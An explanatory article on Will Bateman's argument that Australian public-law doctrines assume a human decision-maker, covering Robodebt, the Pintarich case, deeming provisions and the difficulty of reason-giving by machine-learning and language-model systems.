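# Will Bateman on Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality in Australian Public Law

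## What must an Australian agency do to make a lawful decision?

Australian public law, the body of law that controls what governments may do, has not settled whether a computer system can lawfully exercise a power that Parliament gave to an official. Will Bateman, a law professor at the Australian National University (ANU), took up this question in 2019. Agencies were already using such systems by then. In *iDecide*, the Federal Court judge Melissa Perry (2019) dates the first automated decision-making in Australian government to 1994, at the Department of Veterans' Affairs.

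Bateman (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, (2020) 94 Australian Law Journal 520, that automating statutory powers carries high legal risk. In *Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector*, Bateman and Powles (2021) examined how well existing law had worked for four government systems in Australia, the United States and Britain. Bateman (2021) then drafted a statute, in *Model Law on the Registration of Algorithmic Decision-Systems*, that would require agencies to list their systems on a public register.

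Bateman measures software against rules that courts developed for human officials, so those rules come first.

### Statutory powers and judicial review

A statutory power is a legal power that an Act of Parliament gives to a named official or body, such as the power to grant a visa or raise a debt. The Australian Government Solicitor's briefing *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022) lists the usual recipients in federal law: the holder of an existing office, such as a minister or the secretary who heads a department; a body that Parliament creates for the purpose; and a person whom another official appoints or authorises. The Act usually attaches conditions. It might allow action only when some fact exists, or only once the official is "satisfied" of something, and much of administrative law consists of working out what those conditions require.

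A person who objects to a decision can often seek merits review in a tribunal, which considers the case afresh and may substitute a better decision. Judicial review is narrower because the court examines only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The High Court drew this distinction in *Attorney-General (NSW) v Quin* (Mason, Brennan and colleagues, 1990), which concerned a magistrate whom New South Wales had not reappointed after abolishing the old magistrates' courts. A majority refused to make the government consider the magistrate under its earlier, more generous appointment policy. On Justice Brennan's account, courts declare and enforce the legal limits of a power, and whoever holds the power judges the merits of decisions within those limits.

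### Authority and discretion

Private citizens may do anything the law does not forbid, but a government official needs lawful authority to act, for example to take someone's money or enter their land. In *Plenty v Dillon* (1991), a standard authority on this point, the High Court held that two police officers trespassed when they went onto a farm to serve a summons against the owner's known wishes. Although they were there on official business, neither statute nor common law (judge-made law) permitted the entry. Perry applies the principle to software, reasoning that an agency needs legal authority to use an automated system to make all or part of a decision. Perry thinks that authority should be express.

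Many powers also involve discretion, a choice the statute leaves to the decision-maker. Courts do not dictate the choice, but they control how the official makes it. The official must consider whatever the Act makes relevant and disregard what it makes irrelevant. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister had approved a grant of land to Aboriginal claimants without considering a mining company's corrected information about where its uranium deposit lay. The Act required the minister to consider detriment to others, and the High Court held that the minister had to do so using the most current information the department held. The minister could still decide how much weight to give that detriment.

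An official can also err by fettering a discretion, which means applying a fixed rule or policy without considering the individual case. Agencies may have policies, and those with large caseloads need them, but officials must be willing to depart from a policy when it does not fit the person. The classic welfare case is *Green v Daniels* (1977). Karen Green left school at the end of 1976 and applied for unemployment benefit. The department's instructions treated school leavers as generally ineligible until the summer holidays ended. Justice Stephen of the High Court held that the department had to apply the test in the Act to Green's own circumstances, by considering whether Green was out of work, willing to work and taking reasonable steps to find it. Strictly, the fault lay in an instruction that displaced the Act's own criteria, so the case is as much about misreading a statute as about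 rigidity, and in practice the two errors often occur together.

### Delegation

A lawful decision must also be made by the right official. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, the default rule is that the person to whom Parliament gives a power must exercise it personally. An Act can let that person delegate the power, which means formally transferring it to someone else. The delegate then decides in their own name and on their own judgement. The official who delegated the power may issue guidelines, but cannot dictate the result unless the Act allows it.

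Ministers also rely on a looser arrangement, the Carltona principle, under which an official acts as the minister's alter ego. In law the official's decision is the minister's own, whereas a delegate's decision is the delegate's. The principle comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English case about the wartime requisition of a factory. The Court of Appeal upheld a departmental official's decision that the legislation gave to the minister, because modern ministers have too many functions to perform them all and the minister still answered to Parliament for what the official did. In *O'Reilly v State Bank of Victoria Commissioners* (1983), the High Court extended the principle to the Commissioner of Taxation, reasoning that tax administration would fall into chaos if the commissioner had to deal personally with millions of assessments.

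It does not cover every power. In *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), which the blog Administrative Law Matters discusses, the Act reserved a power to the minister personally. The High Court held that departmental officials had acted unlawfully by screening out requests for the minister's intervention before they reached the minister.

Perry warned against assuming that a power to delegate to a person extends to a machine. Parliament has often avoided the problem with a deeming provision, a section that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Bateman and Powles reproduce the one in Australian social security law, which dates from 2001. Under it, the Secretary of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and any decision a program makes "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

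### Reasons

Australian officials do not always have to give reasons for a decision, meaning a statement of the findings, evidence and reasoning behind it. In *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986), a public servant who had missed out on a more senior post appealed to the Board, which dismissed the appeal and declined to explain why. The High Court held that the Board did not have to, because the common law imposes no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. The court repeated the point in *Wingfoot Australia Partners v Kocak* (2013). *Reconsidering Osmond*, an article published more than thirty years after the ruling, argues for revisiting it through natural justice, the law of fair procedure.

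Duties to give reasons therefore come from statutes, and so does their content. *Wingfoot* concerned a panel of doctors who had assessed a worker's neck injury under a Victorian Act that required reasons. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 200* (2013), the court held that the panel had to explain its actual path of reasoning in enough detail for a court to see whether it contained an error of law. In federal administration, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 entitles many affected people to request a written statement of reasons. Where an Act calls for written reasons, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires them to set out the findings on material facts and refer to the evidence for those findings. People considering whether to sue often first learn from the statement that the decision-maker relied on an irrelevant consideration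 or misread a section of the Act.

### Rule-based systems and machine learning

How these requirements apply to software depends partly on how the software works. A rule-based system applies instructions that people wrote in advance. Bateman and Powles liken it to an advanced calculator that produces Y if the input is X, and Z otherwise. Their example is an imaginary benefit for anyone who is under 45, earned less than $10,000 last year and has no criminal convictions. A program can check those facts repeatedly without fatigue or arithmetic errors, but it cannot respond to a circumstance that its designers left out. Bateman and Powles give visa processing as one use of the technology, and Perry notes that Australia already automates the grant of certain types of visa.

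In machine learning, the software derives its decision rule from data. Perry's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, tested to predict who would reoffend. It drew on five years of records about people the force had taken into custody. A technique called random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, found patterns in those records and used them to make predictions about new detainees. A lawyer can, in principle, check the code of a rule-based visa system against the Act. No official at Durham wrote the rule that the tool applies, so there is no equivalent text to check.

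### Robodebt

The debt-collection system popularly called Robodebt is the best-known failure of automated government in Australia, and it used a method much simpler than machine learning. The federal government used the system between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The system spread the annual figure evenly across the year, compared the result with the income the person had declared to the welfare agency, and treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. The recipient then had to disprove the debt.

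In a simplified, invented example, a student earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights. In January the student leaves the job, starts a course and claims a payment of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully declaring no income. The payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $400, so the student is entitled to the full amount and owes nothing. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have earned $1,000 in each. This cuts the apparent entitlement from $500 to $200 a fortnight, and the system issues a demand for $3,900 (13 × $300).

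Deanna Amato, who brought the test case against the scheme, had a similar year, with six months of full-time work followed by study. Uneven incomes like hers were common. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, writing on the blog Austaxpolicy about a report for the later royal commission, found that only around 5% of people with income on the main unemployment payment had stable incomes across a financial year, and less than 3% of those on youth payments did.

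Averaging was legally defective because a debt existed only if the person had received more than their entitlement in particular fortnights, and an annual average is no evidence of what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019, eight weeks after the date on Bateman's draft article, the government conceded Amato's case in the Federal Court. According to Bateman and Powles, the orders recorded that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed. Carney (2026) lists three failings in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*: averaging in place of actual income, a reversed onus of proof and a failure to apply the correct standard of proof. Together they left the debt decisions with no probative evidence and made them legally irrational.

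The government had also added a 10% penalty to some debts. Bateman and Powles connect this to the rule against fettering, because the decision whether to waive a penalty had to take account of each person's circumstances. The deeming provision did not make the demands lawful, because it allowed the Secretary to use a computer only for decisions that the Secretary had power to make, and the Secretary had no power to demand money on this evidence.

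Tribunals had been reaching the same conclusion since 2016. But a tribunal conducting merits review could correct only the case before it. The government complied with those decisions and continued as before in other cases.

Carney counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, which left the government to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. About $751 million of that was refunds, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*, and the rest was mostly demands that the government cancelled. A class action settlement in 2021 added $112 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called for legislation on automated decisions and uncovered new evidence, after which the class action resumed. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million and brought the total cost to $2.4 billion on Carney's figures. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia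 (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) set aside the original settlement and approved the new one in June 2026.

The central illegality did not depend on a computer. If a clerk had divided a year's income by 26 on paper and posted a demand for the difference, the demand would have been just as unlawful, because the clerk would have had no better evidence of a debt. Officials also used averaging before 2015, but according to Bateman and Powles, they first asked the recipient for payslips, then wrote to the employer, and averaged only if both inquiries failed. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the royal commission found averaging was used relatively rarely in this period. Automation removed the inquiries and multiplied the error. Bateman and Powles say the number of notices rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

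## Why did Bateman doubt that statutory powers can be automated?

Bateman's 2020 argument starts from the kind of decision-maker that public law takes for granted. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Public law doctrines assume a decision-maker with the cognitive capacity to understand complex legal instruments and respond to changing circumstances.
2. They assume that the decision-maker can give clear reasons for exercising public power.
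3. By default, they place legal responsibility for a statutory power on a human being, who also bears political and social responsibility.
4. Those doctrines supply the standards for judging whether an automated decision is lawful.
5. Until a system meets the standards, lawyers should therefore be sceptical of suggestions that it can exercise statutory powers.

Bateman concluded that an agency that wants to automate a statutory power has to show how its system meets the legal standards, and that lawyers may doubt the plan until the agency has done so. Good results alone would not be enough, because judicial review concerns lawfulness, and a program could make better decisions on average than officials do and still make them unlawfully. Bateman did not claim that no machine could ever exercise a statutory power lawfully.

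The argument is weakest where it moves from what the doctrines assume to what they require. Judges developed these doctrines when only people could hold office. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, observed in a 2024 speech that administrative law developed to hold human officials accountable and supervise their discretion. That history explains why the doctrines presuppose a human mind, but it doesn't mean that a court would insist on one. The answer depends on the doctrine, so each premise needs its own assessment.

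### The "human-centric" assumption

The underlying idea, which Bateman and Powles named in the Legal Audit, is public law's "human-centric assumption" that the people who exercise public power have the same cognitive, physical and social capacities as the citizens they govern. Software does not fit this assumption because it can be both more powerful than an official and more limited in what it can consider. The 2020 premises mostly concern these limits, but the power matters too, because a program repeats a mistake in every case, as Robodebt did.

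Bateman and Powles then derived six criteria from the principles of liberal democracy. Citizens should know how a technology uses information and reaches outcomes, and should assent to it through specific legislation. Government should treat each person as an individual ("personhood"). The law should protect basic rights, let people contest decisions before a judge, and provide remedies. For each of four systems, they scored the governing law from 0 to 4 on each criterion. Besides Robodebt, the systems were COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend; the transfer of about 1.6 million British patients' records to Google's subsidiary DeepMind; and a British police force's use of live facial recognition.

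| Criterion | Robodebt | COMPAS | DeepMind | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Assent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personhood | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Basic protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Contestability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Remedial action | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total out of 24 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 11 |

The scores apply to the law, not the software. Robodebt treated people crudely, but the law scores 3 for personhood because it required the department to establish what each person had actually received. The numbers are the two scholars' judgements on a fairly loose scale (they label that 3 "strong" but describe the compliance as moderate), so small differences between columns mean little. The zeros for assent are more informative. To meet that criterion, legislation would have to specify the type of technology, describe how it works and declare its potential harms.

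### Interpretation, discretion and fettering

Premise 1 rests on the rules about reading a statute correctly and exercising a discretion properly. Bateman and Powles argue that rule-based systems make errors partly because complex social practices can't be reduced to code, and partly because of the delay between writing a program and using it. Designers have to decide in advance what an Act means for every case, while officials can leave a hard question open until it arises in someone's case.

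How much this matters depends on the power. A benefit that depends on age and last year's income leaves little to interpret and no discretion to fetter, but if the Act calls for judgement, a program that applies the same rule to everyone breaches the rule against fettering. In *Computer says "no"*, the barrister Dominique Hogan-Doran lists ambiguous legislation and coding errors among the difficulties, but also credits automation with greater consistency and a lower risk of improper motives or bad faith. Courts also set aside decisions made with improper motives or in bad faith, so leaving a decision to an official is not always legally safer than automating it.

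Machine learning raises a different problem because it uses data about other people to make predictions about a person. Bateman and Powles imagine an employer who uses data on 1,000 workers at a Michigan car factory in 1975 to predict which applicants will be reliable. The predictions may be poor for a digital-marketing firm in 2020. Even with suitable data, a score describes a group. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from the COMPAS program that marked him as likely to reoffend. The program's owner accepted that risk assessment predicts group behaviour, not individual behaviour. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still upheld the sentence because the judge had used the score alongside other factors. It added that a score may not "determine" whether an offender goes to prison.

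Bateman and Powles contrast that case with *Director of Public Prosecutions (WA) v Mangolamara* (2007), in which an Australian judge gave risk-assessment tools little weight. The state had relied partly on the tools in seeking to keep an Indigenous man in detention after a sentence for serious sexual offences. The data behind one tool came from untreated English and Canadian offenders, and the judge doubted that the tools took account of the circumstances of Indigenous people in remote communities. Both cases concern judges rather than officials, so they are only analogies for statutory powers. But both courts faced the problem of using data about a group to judge one person, and only the Australian judge treated it as a serious obstacle.

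### Reasons

Australian common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but premise 2 is narrower than such a duty and does not depend on it. If no statute requires an official to explain a decision, the official may keep the reasons private, but a court still expects the official to have had some. Where a statute does require a statement of reasons, the premise becomes an enforceable rule.

Bateman and Powles's practical test is whether a competent 18-year-old can understand how the technology uses information and reaches outcomes as well as they understand how a human decision-maker does. People can follow an official's decision without knowing any neuroscience when the official identifies a rule, produces evidence that someone broke it and explains the penalty.

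Loomis had nothing like this. The owner of COMPAS treated its workings as a trade secret. The Wisconsin court accepted that the scores did not show how the program calculated them, and relied instead on the owner's guide for practitioners. Disclosure would have solved part of the problem. Bateman and Powles acknowledge that a machine-learning system can also indicate how much each input contributed to its result. But a list of contributions still falls short of a legal reason, as the example below shows.

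### Delegation and responsibility

Premise 3 includes the words "by default", and they matter, because Parliament can displace the default and has often done so with deeming provisions.

Delegation law may support human responsibility less than it seems to. Butler's *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* traces the British non-delegation principle to the 1940s. The principle ostensibly kept discretion, and with it political accountability, in the hands of the proper decision-maker, but it has become permissive and now facilitates extensive delegation within departments. A minister's power can lawfully pass through thousands of officials whom the minister has never met. Unlike a program, each of them holds a position, answers to a superior and can face discipline for a bad decision, so passing that power to a program is a larger step than it may look.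 In an abstract on European law that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest finds it increasingly hard to maintain that officials remain the final decision-makers, but holds that an algorithm cannot have the authority either, because it lacks legal standing.

Senior Australian judges still emphasise the human role in public decision-making. In *Opening Remarks* to a national conference on administrative law, Justice Michelle Gordon (2026) called such decision-making "ultimately a human" task. Gordon proposed that any use of AI should begin by identifying the task, the person or system that carries it out, and who is legally responsible for the outcome. The speech is not legally binding, but Gordon sits on the High Court, which is the final authority on these doctrines. The president of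 the Administrative Review Tribunal noted in a speech that the March 2026 edition of the judges' conduct guide, which does not apply to officials, forbids judges to use generative AI for judicial decision-making but allows supportive uses.

### A debt waiver by rule and by score

An invented example shows how the requirements apply together. Suppose an Act allows the Secretary of a department to waive a debt if satisfied that "special circumstances" make this fair. Mara owes $4,200 in overpaid benefits because she did not report some extra income. Her partner controlled her bank account and hid the department's letters, and she explains this in her application.

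The department first uses a rule-based system. Its designers have decided that special circumstances exist if a person spent at least 14 days in hospital, lived in a declared disaster area or went bankrupt. Mara meets none of these tests, so the program issues a refusal.

The department's first error is one of interpretation, because it has replaced the open phrase in the Act with a list of three items. This is close to the error in *Green v Daniels*, where a department's instruction displaced the statutory test. The department has also fettered the discretion, since nobody considered whether Mara's case justified a departure from the list. The program can also err in the applicant's favour. It would waive the debt of someone who spent 15 days in hospital long after incurring it, even though the hospital stay was unconnected with the debt.

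Giving reasons is much less of a problem. The program can print an accurate list of the tests Mara failed, and a lawyer who reads it will see the legal error immediately. The department could fix much of the design by letting the program approve only clear cases and sending everyone else to an official with power to decide.

Next the department tries machine learning. It trains a model on past waiver decisions and refuses any application that scores below 0.5. Mara scores 0.31. Suppose that 1,000 earlier applicants resembled her on the facts in the department's records, and that officials waived the debt for 310 of them. Using the cut-off, the department would refuse all 1,000. Its decisions would match the officials' 69% of the time, but it would refuse all 310 people whose circumstances the officials found special. The power exists for people who differ from others in ways that matter,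 and a model that scores people by their resemblance to past applicants is likely to serve them badly.

The model also reproduces past practice, even when that practice was unlawful. If officials had wrongly ignored control by a partner for years, the model would learn to refuse applications that relied on it. If a court then held that such control counts, an official could apply the ruling the next day and a programmer could add a fourth item to the list, but the model would need new training data or some other correction.

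The reasons requirement is hard to meet here. The department can report that a short tenancy and an earlier debt lowered Mara's score. Those facts may have predicted refusals in the past, but they do not explain why her circumstances are not special, and the Act may make them irrelevant. An official who signed the refusal would be responsible for it, but if they looked only at the score, nobody would have considered Mara's explanation.

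### Language models and the first premise

Neither system could process Mara's written explanation. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text and generates text in response to a request, can process it, compare it with the Act and draft a decision that deals with the hidden letters. The facts behind premise 1 have therefore changed substantially since Bateman wrote in 2019.

Whether such models interpret law reliably enough is a separate question. *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation* in January 2026, responds to scholars and judges who have asked models to resolve disputes about the meaning of legal texts. It finds their experimental results brittle and often arbitrary, and concludes that the models are not currently fit for legal interpretation. This supports premise 1, but the evidence will date quickly because newer models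 have already replaced the ones tested, and the conclusion covers only current models. The article's other criticism may last longer. The experiments showed that a model can produce persuasive, law-like writing without doing legal reasoning, so a persuasive answer is weak evidence that the method behind it is sound.

Eric Alston and William Lehr raise an objection that better models would not remove. Their abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), identifies cases that cannot be resolved from the information available at the time of judgement. Some involve facts that the law did not anticipate. In others, settled facts do not show on which side of a legal line the case falls, or the competing values have no common measure. Mara's claim could be of the second kind, because everyone might agree on what happened and still disagree about whether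 it is "special". A model could give a sensible answer, but two officials could also give sensible answers that conflict. If the law leaves a choice between reasonable answers, the dispute is largely about who has the authority to choose, which brings it back to premise 3.

### Reasons without a reasoner

Premise 2 is harder for a better model to overcome, because a fluent statement does not necessarily give the real basis of a decision. *Wingfoot* required a medical panel to explain its actual path of reasoning. If the department kept its machine-learning score and used a language model to write a letter explaining why it refused Mara, the letter might carefully discuss her partner's conduct, although that conduct played no part in her score of 0.31. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri reject a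 similar arrangement, in which an agency scores benefit claims by the words in them and then uses generative AI to supply a plausible rationale. They object that the rationale imitates earlier explanations without identifying the grounds of the decision.

The position changes if an official reads the file, reaches a view and uses a model to put it into words. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* argues that agencies can meet a duty to give reasons with model-written text in some circumstances, and stresses human oversight. An official who checks the draft and adopts it because it matches their own thinking has given their own reasons. The hardest case is between these two, when the model generates both the result and the reasons. *Administrative Decision-Making With Generative AI* (2026) describes the models' reasoning as opaque and their outputs as sometimes plausible but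 inaccurate. It recommends that models retrieve source documents and that agencies have formal procedures for verifying the output. Those steps can catch an invented fact or a misquoted section, but they cannot confirm that the written reasons produced the result.

People also rationalise their decisions, and a court cannot directly observe what an official was thinking, which weakens any claim that human reasons are always authentic. But an official who signs a false account of their own thinking has done something wrong and can be held to account for it.

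### The official's own mind

In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) argues that accurate reasons are not enough for many decisions, which also require a responsible person to think about the case. He finds support in *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about the protection of land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. The Act required the minister to consider representations from the public, but he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary considers "someone else's view" of the representations. On that reasoning, even a flawless machine summary would not be enough, because the minister would still not have considered the representations himself.

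*Tickner* depended on a particular Act and a minister's personal duty, so it does not govern every routine decision. In a later case about the same kind of duty, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale thinks it excessive to make a minister read every one. Pasquale also accepts that simple, low-stakes decisions, such as issuing a ticket based on video of a car passing a red light or granting a fishing licence online, can be made without a human at first instance, provided that people can appeal to a person reasonably soon. Pasquale regards such cases as relatively rare.

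Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals shows how little a human can contribute to a decision. A Google service analyses hearing transcripts and evidence, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs the decision if they agree. The state expected to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee could hardly read a full transcript in that time. Pasquale cites experts who warned that courts may be unable to correct a factual error the referee misses, because courts cannot substitute their own judgement for the referee's.

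Janina Boughey's *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benefits of AI, including faster and more accurate medical diagnosis, as well as concern about "cognitive surrender" among students who let language models do their assignments. A referee with a long queue has a similar temptation to let a model do the work. Boughey also notes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies, which leaves decision-makers less time for each case.

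Pasquale suggests that the Australian rule against fettering could help people challenge an official who relied too heavily on software, but this reliance would be difficult to prove. Pasquale cites the American scholar Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" to detect rubber-stamping but doubted that anyone could easily define or verify the practice, or check for it with few resources. Samaha also argues that rubber-stamping is sometimes justified, for instance when it keeps decisions good enough without using too many resources. For someone in Mara's position, the evidence would probably be a signed letter discussing her circumstances in detail, which would look much the same whether or not the official had read her application.

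## Have courts, Parliament and other scholars agreed?

In 2018, an Australian appeal court considered a question close to Bateman's in a tax case about a form letter. Two of the three judges held that a decision needs a mental process, which fits Bateman's account of what public law assumes. But the ruling favoured the agency over the taxpayer, and several scholars who share Bateman's worries about automation prefer the dissenting judge's view.

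### The letter in *Pintarich*

Joseph Pintarich lodged several years of tax returns late and by November 2014 owed about $1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer then discussed payment with Pintarich, keyed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest, though the amount was only about $17,000 more than the tax. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

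Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived nearly all the interest, so the tax office had nothing left to decide in 2016. All three judges agreed that this was the natural reading of the letter, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest under this section of the tax Act required both a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

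The majority took its test from *Semunigus*, a refugee case. Everyone in that case accepted that the tribunal member had reached a conclusion, and the issue was whether the decision was final once the member had signed it and handed it to staff.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought it unsafe to borrow a general description of decisions from such a different dispute. The officer had authority to waive the interest, was handling Pintarich's request and deliberately sent a letter that looked like an answer to it. Kerr compared this to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong wording and signs it without checking. Kerr thought a court should ask whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Kerr added that the legal conception of a decision "cannot be static" when software can make all or part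 of a decision.

### What the case settles about automation

*Pintarich* decides little about automated decisions. The tax office's software merged an officer's figures into standard wording that did not say what the officer meant, but it did not assess the request for a waiver. No deeming provision was involved, and both sides accepted that the power to waive interest required a decision. The majority also tied its test to a single section of an Act.

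Huggins argues in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021) that the majority set a broader precedent by accepting a general statement of what decisions involve. Huggins points to that statement's use in *Grass v Slattery* (2018). If a court applied the test to a program that runs without any official's involvement, the output might not count as a decision.

That matters because the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act lets courts review only "decisions". Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, warn of a "perverse incentive" for agencies to avoid review by automating fully. The Constitution also lets people seek review in the High Court, but only against an "officer of the Commonwealth", which courts have taken to mean a natural person. Ng and colleagues think the High Court might still be able to review what an officer does in reliance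 on a program, such as deducting money from a pension.

The incentive is limited, though, because an agency that told a court its program had decided nothing would then have to explain its authority to collect the debt or refuse the benefit. Pintarich was unusual in wanting the computer-generated letter to bind the agency. The assumption that decisions come from human minds disadvantages people in his position because it lets an agency disown what its own system sent.

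The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in *Pintarich* in October 2018. *Actions speak louder than intent*, a note by the law firm Moray & Agnew, reports that the Full Federal Court held unanimously in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026) that whether conduct is a decision under an Act depends largely on its objective character, and that the official's own belief is relevant but not conclusive. This is closer to Kerr's approach than to the majority's in *Pintarich*. However, *Baumgarten* answers a different question, because the dispute was about whether a regulator's seemingly informal conduct was an exercise of statutory power, not about a program, which has no beliefs. An official can misunderstand the legal nature of an act and still have thought about it.

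### What deeming provisions can cure

Deeming provisions avoid much of this difficulty because they remove the objection that nobody gave the computer authority. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is one such provision, and section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 is its counterpart for the immigration minister's decisions. In *Kampf* (2013), the tribunal relied on section 6A to accept as valid a computer's decision that a person had not been an Australian resident at the relevant time.

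A decision can have legal authority without being sensible. In *B & L Whittaker* (2014), a program run by the companies regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had classified "Cairnscrete Pumping" as not "nearly identical" to the registered business name "Cairns Concrete Pumping". The tribunal considered the outcome "quite absurd" but believed the legislation required it to affirm the decision.

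A deeming provision may also answer the objection about discretion, depending on how a court reads it. On a broad reading, Parliament allowed programs to make any decision the Secretary can make, including discretionary ones, and must have accepted that they would apply fixed rules. Bateman saw a mismatch between such provisions and public law doctrine, but thought the provisions would prevail under orthodox principles of statutory interpretation. On a narrower reading, the provision only treats the decision as the Secretary's, and the decision must still meet every legal requirement that would apply if the Secretary had made it personally, including the rule against fettering.

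The narrower reading seems better for social security law. Section 6A provides that the decision "is taken to be" the Secretary's, but not that anyone is taken to have considered the person's circumstances. The government's drafters also treat fettering as a continuing problem. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises agencies that want new legislation, says that a system needs express authority before it makes a decision under an Act. It also warns that Senate committees will check whether the system could fetter a discretion. That check would have little point if the authorising provision removed the problem. However, the note is drafting advice, and a court could disagree with it.

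Ng and colleagues describe a parliamentary committee's concern that section 495A of the Migration Act covers complex or discretionary decisions, including a "public interest" test for some bridging visas, which are temporary. The minister replied that the department's programs do not exercise the minister's personal powers. The Department of Home Affairs also follows what it calls a golden rule, under which a machine may help with a visa application but only a person may refuse it. This rule is only a policy, so a later departmental secretary could drop it.

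Deeming provisions help least when someone asks for reasons. If the law treats the Secretary as the decision-maker, the Secretary is the natural person to ask for an explanation, but may never have heard of the case. Ng and colleagues discuss an example, *Re Schouten* (2011), in which a department's representative could not explain to the tribunal how the department had calculated a person's youth allowance. The database and its programming had become too complex for the calculation to be replicated. The tribunal eventually established that the amount was correct, but the tribunal member still called for a plain English explanation, because without one people cannot understand or challenge such a decision. The case also shows that systems can produce opaque results without machine learning.

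These provisions also don't always identify a responsible human. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says the law should nominate a natural person as ultimately responsible, but adds that the nominee can be an organisation with its own legal personality. Business names law nominates an organisation by treating a program's decision as ASIC's. An organisation can be sued and correct its mistakes, but naming one is further from the individual responsibility Bateman had in mind than naming a minister or secretary would be.

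### How Parliament passed the provisions

If deeming provisions can displace ordinary public law, it matters how carefully Parliament considered them. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, searched the federal register of legislation for phrases such as "use of computer programs" and found 35 provisions then in force. They read the explanatory memorandums and the second reading debates, where members discuss a bill's purpose and clauses. They scored a provision 1 if they found no discussion of it, 2 if the discussion only restated or described it, and 3 if the discussion was more substantive.

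| Level of discussion | Entries in the list |
|---|---|
| No discussion (1) | 14 |
| Restatement or description only (2) | 11 |
| Some substantive discussion (3) | 4 |
| No debate located | 6 |

Section 6A scored 1 and section 495A scored 2. Thirteen of the provisions were introduced in omnibus bills, which make many unrelated changes at once. In 2012, when the Senate considered two such provisions for child support, Senator Fifield admitted "there is a gap in my knowledge there" and planned to ask about the practice at a later hearing. Jobberns and Guihot found no record that anyone asked.

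The four provisions that Parliament discussed substantively all passed in 2017, after Robodebt had become controversial. Three concerned veterans' compensation and benefits, and members asked whether a program could handle the nuances of claims. The government then explained that a program could not be authorised to reject a claim for liability. Of the 35 provisions, only these three had any such limit.

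The totals count one emissions law twice, and five of the six entries for which no debate was found are export-quota orders, which do not pass through Parliament as bills. The study also left out parliamentary committees, where members do much of their detailed scrutiny. The main finding still holds, since 25 of the 29 entries with debates had no discussion beyond description. It is also consistent with the score of zero that Bateman and Powles gave Robodebt for democratic assent. A brief debate does not invalidate an Act, but it makes it harder to argue that Parliament deliberately gave up the protections for discretion and reasons.

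### Other scholars on law and code

Huggins and Bateman largely agree about interpretation. Each instruction in code has a fixed meaning, while a court reads statutory words in context and may depart from their ordinary meaning. Any amendment to a statute could also make existing code wrong, and Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month on average between 2013 and 2017.

Huggins adds that the Constitution prevents an agency from asking a court to approve its reading of a statute before it switches on an automated system. Federal courts can hear only real disputes about someone's rights, duties or liabilities, and cannot give advisory opinions. Yet only a court can settle whether the code applies the statute correctly, because Australian courts do not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. By the time someone brings a case, the program may have repeated an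 error thousands of times.

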